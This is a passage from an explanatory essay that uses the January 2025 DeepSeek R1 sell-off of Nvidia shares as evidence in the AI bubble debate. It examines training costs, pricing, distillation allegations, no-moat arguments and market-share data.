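# The DeepSeek shock of January 2025 as evidence in the AI bubble debate

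## What happened in January 2025, and why did Nvidia fall?

The DeepSeek shock was a sudden fall in American technology share prices on Monday 27 January 2025, a week after a little-known Chinese company, DeepSeek, released an AI model named R1. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips that run AI, lost 17% of its market value (its share price times its number of shares) that day. The loss of about $589 billion was more than twice the previous record for a one-day loss by any company, which Nvidia had also set, in September 2024.

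People soon cited the fall in an older argument about whether AI was a bubble, meaning that asset prices or investment stood well above what realistic expected profits justified. Sceptics such as Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, took it as proof that AI companies had no moat (a lasting advantage that protects profits from competitors) and were paying for far more computing than they needed. Others replied that investors had misread DeepSeek's costs, and that people would use more AI as it got cheaper, which would increase chip purchases.

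### DeepSeek, R1 and the demand for chips

Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, and High-Flyer paid for its research. Like other language models, R1 produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a piece of a word, and AI companies count and price the use of their models in tokens. R1 is also a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering and so uses more computing per answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, only four months before R1.

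Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, finds that R1 broadly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning and differed mainly in price. DeepSeek charged less than a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1, and reported a computing cost of under $6 million for training the model on which R1 was built. It also released R1 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download and run the trained parameters, though the training data and code need not be public. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion in each pass, which reduces the computing it needs.

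Nvidia dominates the market for GPUs, the chips that do most of the work of training AI models and of inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. A large data centre holds many thousands of them. Investors had learned from several years of results that more computing made better models, and they expected the need for it to keep growing. The largest buyers' spending plans supported that expectation. On 21 January, the day after R1 came out, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. On 24 January Meta, the owner of Facebook, said that its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips in them) would be $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025.

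Much of that spending ends up as Nvidia's revenue, so Nvidia's share price depended on a forecast of how much computing AI would need. Although American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, it had come close to matching the leading models, apparently with far less computing. If others could do the same, Taboga explains, then analysts had forecast too much demand for chips, and the spending plans that depended on that demand were too high.

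### The sell-off and its size

DeepSeek had published the low training cost a month before Nvidia fell, in a technical report released on 26 December 2024 with V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. R1 followed on Monday 20 January, a public holiday when American stock exchanges were closed. Nvidia's shares rose for most of that week and closed on Friday 24 January at $142.62, up from $137.71 before the release. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's chat app had passed ChatGPT to lead Apple's chart of free apps in the United States, and Nvidia closed that day at $118.42. On Tuesday it rose 8.9% to $128.99, recovering a little over two fifths of the loss.

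Press reports put Monday's loss at either $589 billion or $593.7 billion. Both figures describe the same fall of $24.20 a share, but they imply share counts of about 24.3 billion and 24.5 billion, a difference of less than 1%. Nvidia's share count changes from one quarterly filing to the next as the company buys back shares and issues new ones to staff, so data services were most likely using counts from different dates.

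Nvidia's January 2025 record for dollars lost in one day appears still to stand, although the company came near it in November 2026, when doubts about AI spending and a scandal around its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pulled its shares down. On 20 November they closed 14.01% lower at $125.53, the steepest one-day fall since January 2025 (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*). Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion the evening before, almost exactly its value on the eve of the DeepSeek sell-off, so the smaller percentage fall also meant a smaller dollar loss, roughly $490 billion. A 9.26% fall earlier that month (Puri, 2026, *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*) works out at around $450 billion. On 4 December the shares were down 9.14% during trading, at a market value of $3.30 trillion (每日经济新闻, 2026, *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%*, in Chinese). That is a loss of some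 $330 billion, and a new record would have taken a fall of about 16%.

Nvidia's loss over the week to 20 November 2026 was the largest in any one week, according to *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026). *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) put the company's loss by that day at more than $2.5 trillion since its high on 6 October. The DeepSeek sell-off was narrower. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 3.7% on 20 November 2026, a drop that NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) attributed to AI stocks. The index fell only 1.5% on 27 January 2025, though Nvidia did worse that day than on 20 November 2026.

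### Who lost and who gained

The uneven spread of the losses is better evidence of what investors were thinking than the headline figure. Taboga measured each change over one trading day, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. The study compares the episode with the market's response to a later Chinese model, Kimi K3.

| Company or index | Place in the AI business | Change |
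|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells AI chips | −17.0% |
| SOX index | Semiconductor companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | Buys and designs chips, sells cloud computing and its own models | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Buys chips, sells cloud computing, part-owner of OpenAI | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Buys and designs chips, sells cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Buys chips, gives its models away | +1.9% |
| Nasdaq 100 | Large companies, many in technology | −3.0% |
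| S&P 500 | Large American companies | −1.5% |

The companies that supply computing lost the most. Besides chipmakers, these included Constellation Energy and Vistra, two electricity producers that expected to sell power to data centres. Each lost more than a fifth of its value that day. Shares in Meta and Amazon, which were among the largest buyers of chips, held steady or rose. If good models need less computing, Meta can build what it planned for less money, or build more for the same money, and any saving comes out of Nvidia's sales. The pattern fits a belief that profits would move from the sellers of computing to its users. It fits less well with a general loss of faith in AI, which should also have hurt Meta, because Meta had promised to spend a very large sum on AI data centres three days earlier.

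Still, the contrast between sellers and buyers is imperfect. Amazon's 0.2% gain is indistinguishable from no change, and Meta rose 1.9%, a move its shares often make without major news. Microsoft and Alphabet both fell, although they buy enormous numbers of chips. They also rent out computing and have a stake in the sale of expensive models (Microsoft through OpenAI, Alphabet through its own Gemini), so cheap competition could hurt them in one business while helping them in another. The buyers' gains also don't show that the sellers were fairly priced, because a bubble confined to chip shares would have produced much the same table.

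Taboga calls these returns descriptive and does not treat them as the effect of R1. An event study that aims to measure cause and effect usually estimates how each share would have moved anyway, given the movement of the whole market, and subtracts that. These returns are raw price changes with no such adjustment, and companies were reporting quarterly results in the same days. Taboga also does not treat Nvidia's 17% fall as an upper limit on R1's effect, because unrelated good news may have offset part of it.

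The study's choice of dates is also a problem, because it takes its window from market commentary about when prices moved, and a window placed around a large move will always contain one. Measured from the last close before R1's release, $137.71, Nvidia was up more than 3% by 24 January and down 14% by 27 January. DeepSeek is still the likely cause of Nvidia's fall that Monday, since no rival explanation accounts for a 17% drop in the leading chip company while the S&P 500 lost 1.5%. But the size of the fall is a change in price, and it would be a mistake to use it as a measure of how much R1 had changed Nvidia's prospects.

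### Why the fall came a week late

The cost of training V3 had been public since December, and R1 and its prices since 20 January, yet Nvidia's shares at first rose. The delay before they fell is hard to reconcile with the textbook view that share prices reflect public information almost at once.

Drawing on market commentary, Taboga suggests that investors waited for confirmation. A company can easily make claims about its own costs and test scores, and few fund managers can check them. By the weekend of 25 January, outside engineers had tried the model and published their analyses. These included a long essay by the investor Jeffrey Emanuel on the case against Nvidia's shares. The app chart also showed that ordinary people were using the product. On this account, the price moved because of new evidence that DeepSeek's claims were credible.

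Attention probably played a part too. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted weekly mentions of five families of AI models in seventeen communities on the social network Bluesky, from marine biologists to artists opposed to AI, between January 2025 and August 2026. DeepSeek had the highest peak of the period, around the release of R1, and its mentions then fell and stayed low. The peak came at nearly the same time across a broad range of communities, which suggests that people with no professional interest in chips heard of DeepSeek all at once. This evidence bears only loosely on the share price, because these were not communities of investors, the counts are weekly, and some of the posts must have been about the crash itself.

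A third possibility is bad timing. In the first days after the release, American investors were focused on a new president's inauguration and the Stargate announcement, which was good news for chip sellers. Stargate may have masked a decline that had already begun, since Nvidia fell about 3% on the Friday. These explanations are compatible, and prices alone don't show how much of the fall each one explains. If attention mattered much, though, the size of Monday's drop depended partly on how many investors changed their minds on the same day, and not only on how far the facts had changed.

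### How little it takes to move a share by 17%

The arithmetic of share prices shows that a company can lose $589 billion in market value in a day even if little of that value was imaginary.

A share is worth the cash that it will bring its owner in the future, marked down for the wait and the risk. Let C be next year's cash flow, g the rate at which it grows every year after that, and r the yearly return that investors demand for holding the share. Cash that arrives n years from now is worth its amount divided by (1 + r)ⁿ today. Adding up all the years gives

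C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

and, so long as r is larger than g, the sum comes to a short formula for the price:

P = C/(r − g).

A share with a cash flow of $1 next year, a required return of 10% and expected growth of 6% has a price of 1/(0.10 − 0.06), or $25. If news leads investors to expect growth of 5.2% instead, the price falls by about 17%, to 1/(0.10 − 0.052), or $20.83. Expected growth has dropped by only 0.8 percentage points, and next year's cash flow has not changed.

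How far the price falls depends on the gap between r and g. With expected growth of 2%, the gap would be eight points, and the same cut of 0.8 points would lower the price by only 9%. Shares in fast-growing companies have a narrow gap. Most of their value lies in distant years, so small changes in expectations about those years move their prices a lot. In the original example, the small cut in growth lowers the price as much as losing every payment for the first five years, with later payments unchanged.

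The formula greatly simplifies how analysts value a company. No company grows at 6% for ever, and Nvidia's revenue had more than doubled over the previous year, so analysts forecast the early years one at a time and use a formula like this for the years beyond. The price is still sensitive to the growth forecast in these fuller models, and it is also sensitive to the return investors require. If investors had kept the same growth forecast but become less sure of it, and so required a return of 10.8% instead of 10%, the price would have fallen by the same 17%. R1 may have both lowered investors' growth forecasts and raised the return they required.

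Nvidia's shares later made an extreme move in the other direction. They rose 31.48% on 23 November 2026 after the board reinstated Huang as chief executive, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's market value, the largest one-day increase on record, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). In the example above, growth of about 7% instead of 6%, or a required return about one point lower, would produce a rise of that size. Hardly anyone would conclude from the jump alone that Nvidia had been grossly underpriced the Friday before.

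Whether a share is in a bubble depends on the level of its price, but a one-day return measures only the change. Suppose enthusiasm had pushed the $25 share to $50, double what its cash flows justify. If the same news arrived and enthusiasm still doubled the price, the share would fall to $41.67, again by 17%, so the percentage alone could not show whether the share had been fairly priced. Nvidia's fall therefore fits at least three explanations. The price may have been reasonable on both Friday and Monday, with real news in between. It may have been too high on Friday, and DeepSeek exposed this. Or investors may have panicked on Monday and left the price too low at the close. Tuesday's rebound gives the third explanation some support, but a price can also partly recover when a bubble has only partly deflated. Choosing between the explanations requires an estimate of how much AI chips would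 earn in the future, which in January 2025 depended on how little computing DeepSeek had really needed.

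## What did DeepSeek show about the cost of building AI?

The "$6 million model" of the January headlines was V3, not R1, and the $6 million was the rental value of the chips during V3's final training run. DeepSeek set out the sum in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), counting in GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour). It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the better-known H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Training it to handle longer documents took 119,000 more, and tuning its answers took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which gives

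(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) × $2 = $5.576 million.

The figure is an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the chips for the run. DeepSeek did not pay this amount, because it runs most of its own data centres. DeepSeek noted that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and it also excludes staff costs. It covers less than two months of chip use. Rent for that period would normally cover only a small share of the chips' purchase price, but somebody had to buy the whole cluster before the run could start.

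The sum also excludes the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, in which the model practised on problems and received rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of that stage, $294,000, in September 2025, when *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The January version of the paper did not include the figure, as CTV News pointed out. According to the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours to train R1, and preparing example answers took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is roughly 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This was in addition to the cost of V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained, so the two final runs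 together cost a little under $5.9 million.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek as a company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, with another $944 million to operate them. The firm believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The server estimate is uncertain, since Deccan Herald gave it as $1.3 billion when it reported the study. DeepSeek shared the machines with its parent, High-Flyer, and used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research.

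The $1.6 billion figure covers equipment that will be used for years on many models, so treating it as the cost of V3 would be as wrong as treating $5.576 million as the cost of DeepSeek. A rough middle figure is the purchase price of the 2,048 GPUs that trained V3. At an average of $32,000 per GPU ($1.6 billion divided by 50,000), they would have cost about $65 million.

### Comparing training runs with training runs

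Much of the alarm in January came from comparing the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Comparisons between individual models could also be misleading. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would put those at about $280 million each. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in 2023 that training its large models cost "much more" than $100 million. But Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better than V3 at some important tasks, had cost "a few $10M's" to train.

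GPU-hours are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on what each company paid for its chips. The Llama figure below comes from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) and the rest from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). The last column shows what each run would cost at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed.

| Model and developer | Parameters used per token | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
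|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (DeepSeek) | 37 billion | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 30.8 million | $61.7 million |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss public institutions) | 70 billion | about 6 million | about $12 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 billion | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |

V3 took about an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1, which performed no better. The saving was large, but far less than fiftyfold. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model released in August 2025, took fewer hours than V3, so within eight months an American company was reporting training runs of similar size. R1's low cost is also believable, because the Chinese company MiniMax reported using about 258,000 H800-hours, or $530,000, for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's computing because the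 amount was large, but these later figures count against that suspicion.

Outsiders can partly check the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size on the amount of text DeepSeek reported would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the company's figure of 2.8 million. Outsiders can confirm the model's size because its weights are public, but they have to take DeepSeek's word for the amount of text.

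### How DeepSeek saved computing

Most of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek divided V3's 671 billion parameters into many small networks, or experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and uses only the few with the highest scores, so that 37 billion parameters do the work. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

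where N is the number of parameters in use per token and D the number of tokens. For V3 this comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 671 billion parameters every time would have taken eighteen times as many. The difficulty is that a few popular experts can end up with most of the tokens while the chips that hold the others stand idle. DeepSeek dealt with this by lowering the scores of overloaded experts slightly after each training step and raising those of neglected ones.

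Llama 3.1 has no experts and uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so this difference in design accounts for nearly all of the elevenfold gap in GPU-hours.

Another method mainly made V3 cheaper to run. To write each token, a language model uses stored data about every earlier token, and in a long conversation this data fills the chip's memory. DeepSeek compressed the data for each token into one short list of numbers, from which the model can recover the necessary information. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in memory at about 93%, which lets the same hardware serve more users at once.

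DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers use less memory and chips can multiply them faster, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for sensitive steps. V3's design alone would account for nearly all the computing hours it saved, so the extra speed from shorter numbers probably offset other handicaps, such as the H800's slow connections to neighbouring chips.

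Few of these ideas were new in January 2025. DeepSeek had published the memory compression technique in May 2024 with an earlier model, V2. DeepSeek described V3 as the first proof that 8-bit training works at very large scale, but Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American laboratories had been training this way for some time.

### Why R1's price was not its cost

DeepSeek's advantage was larger in price than in engineering. It charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 through its API, the interface through which software pays to use a model. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much in both cases.

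A seller can set a price above its costs to make a profit, or below them to win customers. When R1 came out, o1 had few rivals, so OpenAI could charge far more than its costs. DeepSeek had reason to charge little, and Patel and colleagues thought it was serving R1 at cost to gain market share. They also pointed out that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 at a lower price, and was probably making a profit on it. R1's price would not have shocked investors if they had compared it with Google's.

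R1's open weights allowed a better test, because any company with enough GPUs could run the model and set its own price. Several American hosts did so within weeks. Some charged close to DeepSeek's price and others several times as much, but all charged far less than OpenAI did for o1. New hosts may also sell at a loss, but they had no reason to protect DeepSeek's reputation. Their prices make it unlikely that R1 was secretly expensive to run, and suggest that much of the price gap between R1 and o1 was OpenAI's margin.

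### Was this ordinary progress?

Amodei made the best-known case that investors had overreacted. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week of the sell-off, he argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". AI companies keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Amodei guessed that this cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, by about as much as if it had been trained with half the computing, so he considered an eightfold saving normal.

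Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, so V3 beat Amodei's trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. His figure of "a few $10M's" suggests that it probably didn't, or not by much. The argument depends on a training cost that Anthropic has never published and on its chief executive's opinion of a competitor's model, in an essay written to defend export controls. But Amodei accepts DeepSeek's own cost figure and questions only the comparison.

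Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, reached a similar conclusion from public data. It estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance after pre-training was shrinking about threefold a year, and it did not regard V3's tenfold saving over comparable models as highly unusual. That is harder to accept on the arithmetic alone. If the need for computing falls by a factor of a each year, a saving of k times takes

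t = ln k / ln a

years. An elevenfold saving takes 2.2 years at Epoch AI's rate and 1.7 years at Amodei's, but V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1. By that comparison DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend.

The most likely explanation is that Llama was inefficient for its date. Mixture of experts was already well known in 2024, and Meta chose not to use it. V3 looks exceptional compared with Llama but ordinary compared with Claude. The trend is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), later estimated gains of about sixfold a year, which would shorten the time needed for an elevenfold saving to 1.3 years. No single rate fits all models, because many improvements do little for small models and much more for large ones, as Davidson discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026).

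Figures from Anthropic now suggest that outsiders had been overestimating how much computation leading models take to train. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, counting reinforcement learning, and that many used "considerably less". The passage is quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that people often overestimate the company's training compute, according to a Chinese-language report by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since Kaplan's figure covers only "most" of the models.

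That ceiling is still about thirty times the computing that went into V3. At V3's cost per operation, that much computing would cost roughly $170 million, in a year when Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The final run of a single model is a small part of spending at both Anthropic and DeepSeek.

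### The distillation allegations

DeepSeek's figures would also be misleading if American companies had unknowingly supplied some of its training data. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and American AI companies' terms of use forbid customers to build competing models this way. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and others of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*).

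In September 2026, the American government also made the charge. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3. They called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. But most of the twelve models they list as sources, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1, so they could have helped DeepSeek with later updates but not with the models that alarmed investors in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, were available in time.

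DeepSeek's researchers deny that R1 learned by copying other models' reasoning, though they accept that V3's training data probably included some AI-written text from the web (Particle.news, *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*). Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered new reports in October that DeepSeek had trained a newer model on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

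Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published an estimate of how much distillation improved V3 or R1, or of what DeepSeek would have spent without it. The GPU-hour figure could be accurate even if the allegations are true, because training on another model's output takes about as much computation as training on any other text. But if they are true, DeepSeek could train a model close to the frontier for $5.576 million only because other companies had already paid to develop frontier models.

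## Did DeepSeek show that AI companies have no lasting advantage?

If a newcomer can cheaply match a model that other companies spent billions to develop, those companies may never earn their money back. Zitron and Marcus both drew this conclusion from DeepSeek in the week of the sell-off. Zitron, who also runs a public relations firm, had been telling readers since early 2024 that generative AI was a con. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who once sold a machine-learning company to Uber, had argued for years that language models were too unreliable to be the basis for future AI.

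### The no-moat argument

Zitron argued in *Deep Impact* that the apparent cost of building a leading model had kept competitors out, since a start-up seemed to need the backing of Microsoft, Google or Amazon. DeepSeek had no such backer, yet it nearly matched OpenAI at far lower prices. It also published its weights and methods, so other companies could host the models or build their own versions. When many companies sell nearly the same product, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. OpenAI was already losing billions of dollars a year, and matching DeepSeek's prices would deepen its losses. Zitron therefore saw nothing to justify valuations of about $150 billion for OpenAI and $60 billion for Anthropic. He predicted the "eventual collapse of the API market" for both, and thought they no longer had a moat that would help them raise capital.

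DeepSeek surprised Zitron, but Marcus thought it confirmed his earlier forecast. In March 2024 he had predicted price wars, seven to ten models as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 by the end of the year, and modest profits divided among their makers. On the day of the sell-off, Marcus (2025) wrote in *China just redefined the global AI race* that there was "almost no moat left whatsoever" and that technical leads would last months or even weeks. He thought OpenAI might become the WeWork of AI, a reference to the office-rental company that investors had once valued at $47 billion.

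The two men disagreed about who would suffer most. Zitron doubted that the big cloud companies could justify buying many more GPUs. Marcus thought people would still need GPUs, and saw a greater danger to OpenAI and Anthropic, because price wars would undercut their hopes of profit. In *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek*, Marcus (2025) also wrote that AI was "ultimately worth trillions", though perhaps not the kind built on language models. Zitron saw no multi-trillion-dollar industry in generative AI. If Marcus was right, investors had backed the wrong companies and the wrong technique, and better choices could still pay off.

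Marcus and Zitron also disagreed about costs. In his newsletter, Marcus warned that R1 was still expensive to run, especially when it reasoned for longer. Zitron inferred from DeepSeek's prices that its models were about 30 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's, but much of that price gap was probably OpenAI's profit margin on o1. Such a margin supports the claim that competition would force prices down, but it is hard to reconcile with Zitron's statement that OpenAI lost money on every transaction.

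### Cheaper models and profits

DeepSeek also disproved Zitron's belief that nobody could make language models more efficient, which was why he had argued that they had no path to profit. He admitted that he had assumed this "incorrectly" and blamed the American companies, which he thought had so much money that they had never bothered to try. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the steady fall in costs that Amodei described, or with Google's earlier and cheaper reasoning model. Zitron himself noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o used a technique similar to DeepSeek's mixture of experts.

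A simple formula shows why the admission matters. A model company's profit is roughly

profit = (p − c) × q − F,

where p is the price of a million tokens, c is the cost of running the model to produce them, q is the number of millions sold, and F is the fixed cost of research, training and staff.

An imaginary company sells a billion of these units at $10 each, with a running cost of $8 per unit and fixed costs of $5 billion. It makes $2 billion on its sales but loses $3 billion after fixed costs. If better methods cut the running cost to $2 and the price stays at $10, the company makes a profit of $3 billion. But competitors may adopt the same methods and force the price down to $3. The company then makes only $1 billion on its sales and loses $4 billion, more than it lost before the improvement. To break even at the new price, it would have to sell five times as many units.

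Cheaper inference therefore undermines the claim that AI must lose money because it costs too much to run, though a price war can cause losses again. After DeepSeek, Zitron's argument relied much more on a price war, as Marcus's had from the start. Zitron also doubted that lower prices would attract many new customers, and without them the fivefold rise in sales would not happen.

### What customers pay for

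Prices fall to the running cost only if buyers regard the products as interchangeable. Taboga argues that they don't, because customers buy a service, and downloading a model's weights gives them only one part of it. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code includes software that instructs the model, lets it run programs and deals with failures. The supplier also provides search over current information, enough GPUs to answer quickly, and a contract that covers security and reliability.

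Switching suppliers also takes work. A company that has connected an agent to its code and databases has to set up permissions again and repeat its tests, and an individual loses their conversation history. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier they can hold liable. Some also avoid Chinese companies, which must by law cooperate with state intelligence. Using an American host that runs DeepSeek's weights avoids part of that problem.

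Taboga compares open-weight models with the open-source software that spread in the 1990s. Free web-server software helped to create the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and, later, cloud computing. But companies whose products had a good free substitute still lost business. The comparison supports Taboga's view that profits move to other parts of an industry when one part becomes free, but it also suggests that a company that sells mainly that part could lose out.

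Private data may offer less protection, because a competitor might recover much of its value through distillation. Taboga points to a weakness of copying on long tasks. Suppose that at each step a copied model has a small chance ε of departing from what the original would have done. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

If a model trained to copy another has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10% in a task of 100 steps and 63% in a task of 1,000. The original model seldom made these mistakes, so its outputs contain few examples of how to recover from them, and one mistake can spoil the whole task. A developer can reduce the problem by adding its own reinforcement learning, and Taboga considers it an open question how strong this protection is.

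### Evidence from OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. Taboga used its data to estimate the traffic of closed models (those without public weights) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, tokens | Four US labs' closed models, tokens | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
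| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four labs' traffic grew almost fortyfold in eighteen months, so cheap competitors did not drive them out of the market. But their share fell by nearly two thirds because everyone else's traffic grew much faster. It is hard to credit DeepSeek with this change, because the share hardly moved in the year after R1. Almost all of the fall came in the first half of 2026, as developers adopted later models.

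A study that Taboga cites, covering May to September 2025, had found that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. Users paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, although the open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Taboga interpreted this premium as a sign of loyalty or switching costs. The study did not measure exactly the same thing as the table, but the later fall suggests that many of these users were willing to leave once the alternatives improved. For example, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save millions of dollars.

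OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market and probably exaggerates how easily customers switch. Its users are mostly developers who can try another company's model by changing a line of code. The data leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and the contracts that large companies sign directly with a lab or through a cloud provider. Counting tokens also gives cheap models a lot of weight. At the average prices from the 2025 study, and treating all the other models as open, 23% of the tokens would still account for about 71% of spending, down from 93% in January 2025. Prices have changed since then, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a lab can keep most of its share of spending after losing most of its share of tokens.

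### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights openly. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. Unlike R1, it was not especially cheap, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

If no model company had any protection, another strong open model should have hurt them all. Taboga found that two Chinese labs, Zhipu AI (−35.1%) and MiniMax (−17.1%), lost the most between the market closes of 15 and 17 July. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models alongside much larger businesses, lost only 0.7% and 1.3%. Contracts for betting on the value of the unlisted American labs fell 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic, but they traded on cryptocurrency exchanges and may have been too illiquid to be a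 good guide.

The pattern fits Taboga's view that a lab is most exposed when it sells little besides a model. Some of it has a simpler explanation, which is that Zhipu had offered the best open-weight model until K3 replaced it. Shares were also reacting to company results, a fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Even so, a rival's release coincided with one lab losing a third of its market value in two days, roughly what Zitron and Marcus had expected to happen to OpenAI and Anthropic.

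Later events supported both sides. Within days Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them, so having the weights was not enough to run a business. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which passed K3 on the index and supported Marcus's remark about short technical leads. K3 had also ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic's accusations might suggest, the errors that build up in a copied model did not hold it back much.

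### OpenAI and Anthropic since the sell-off

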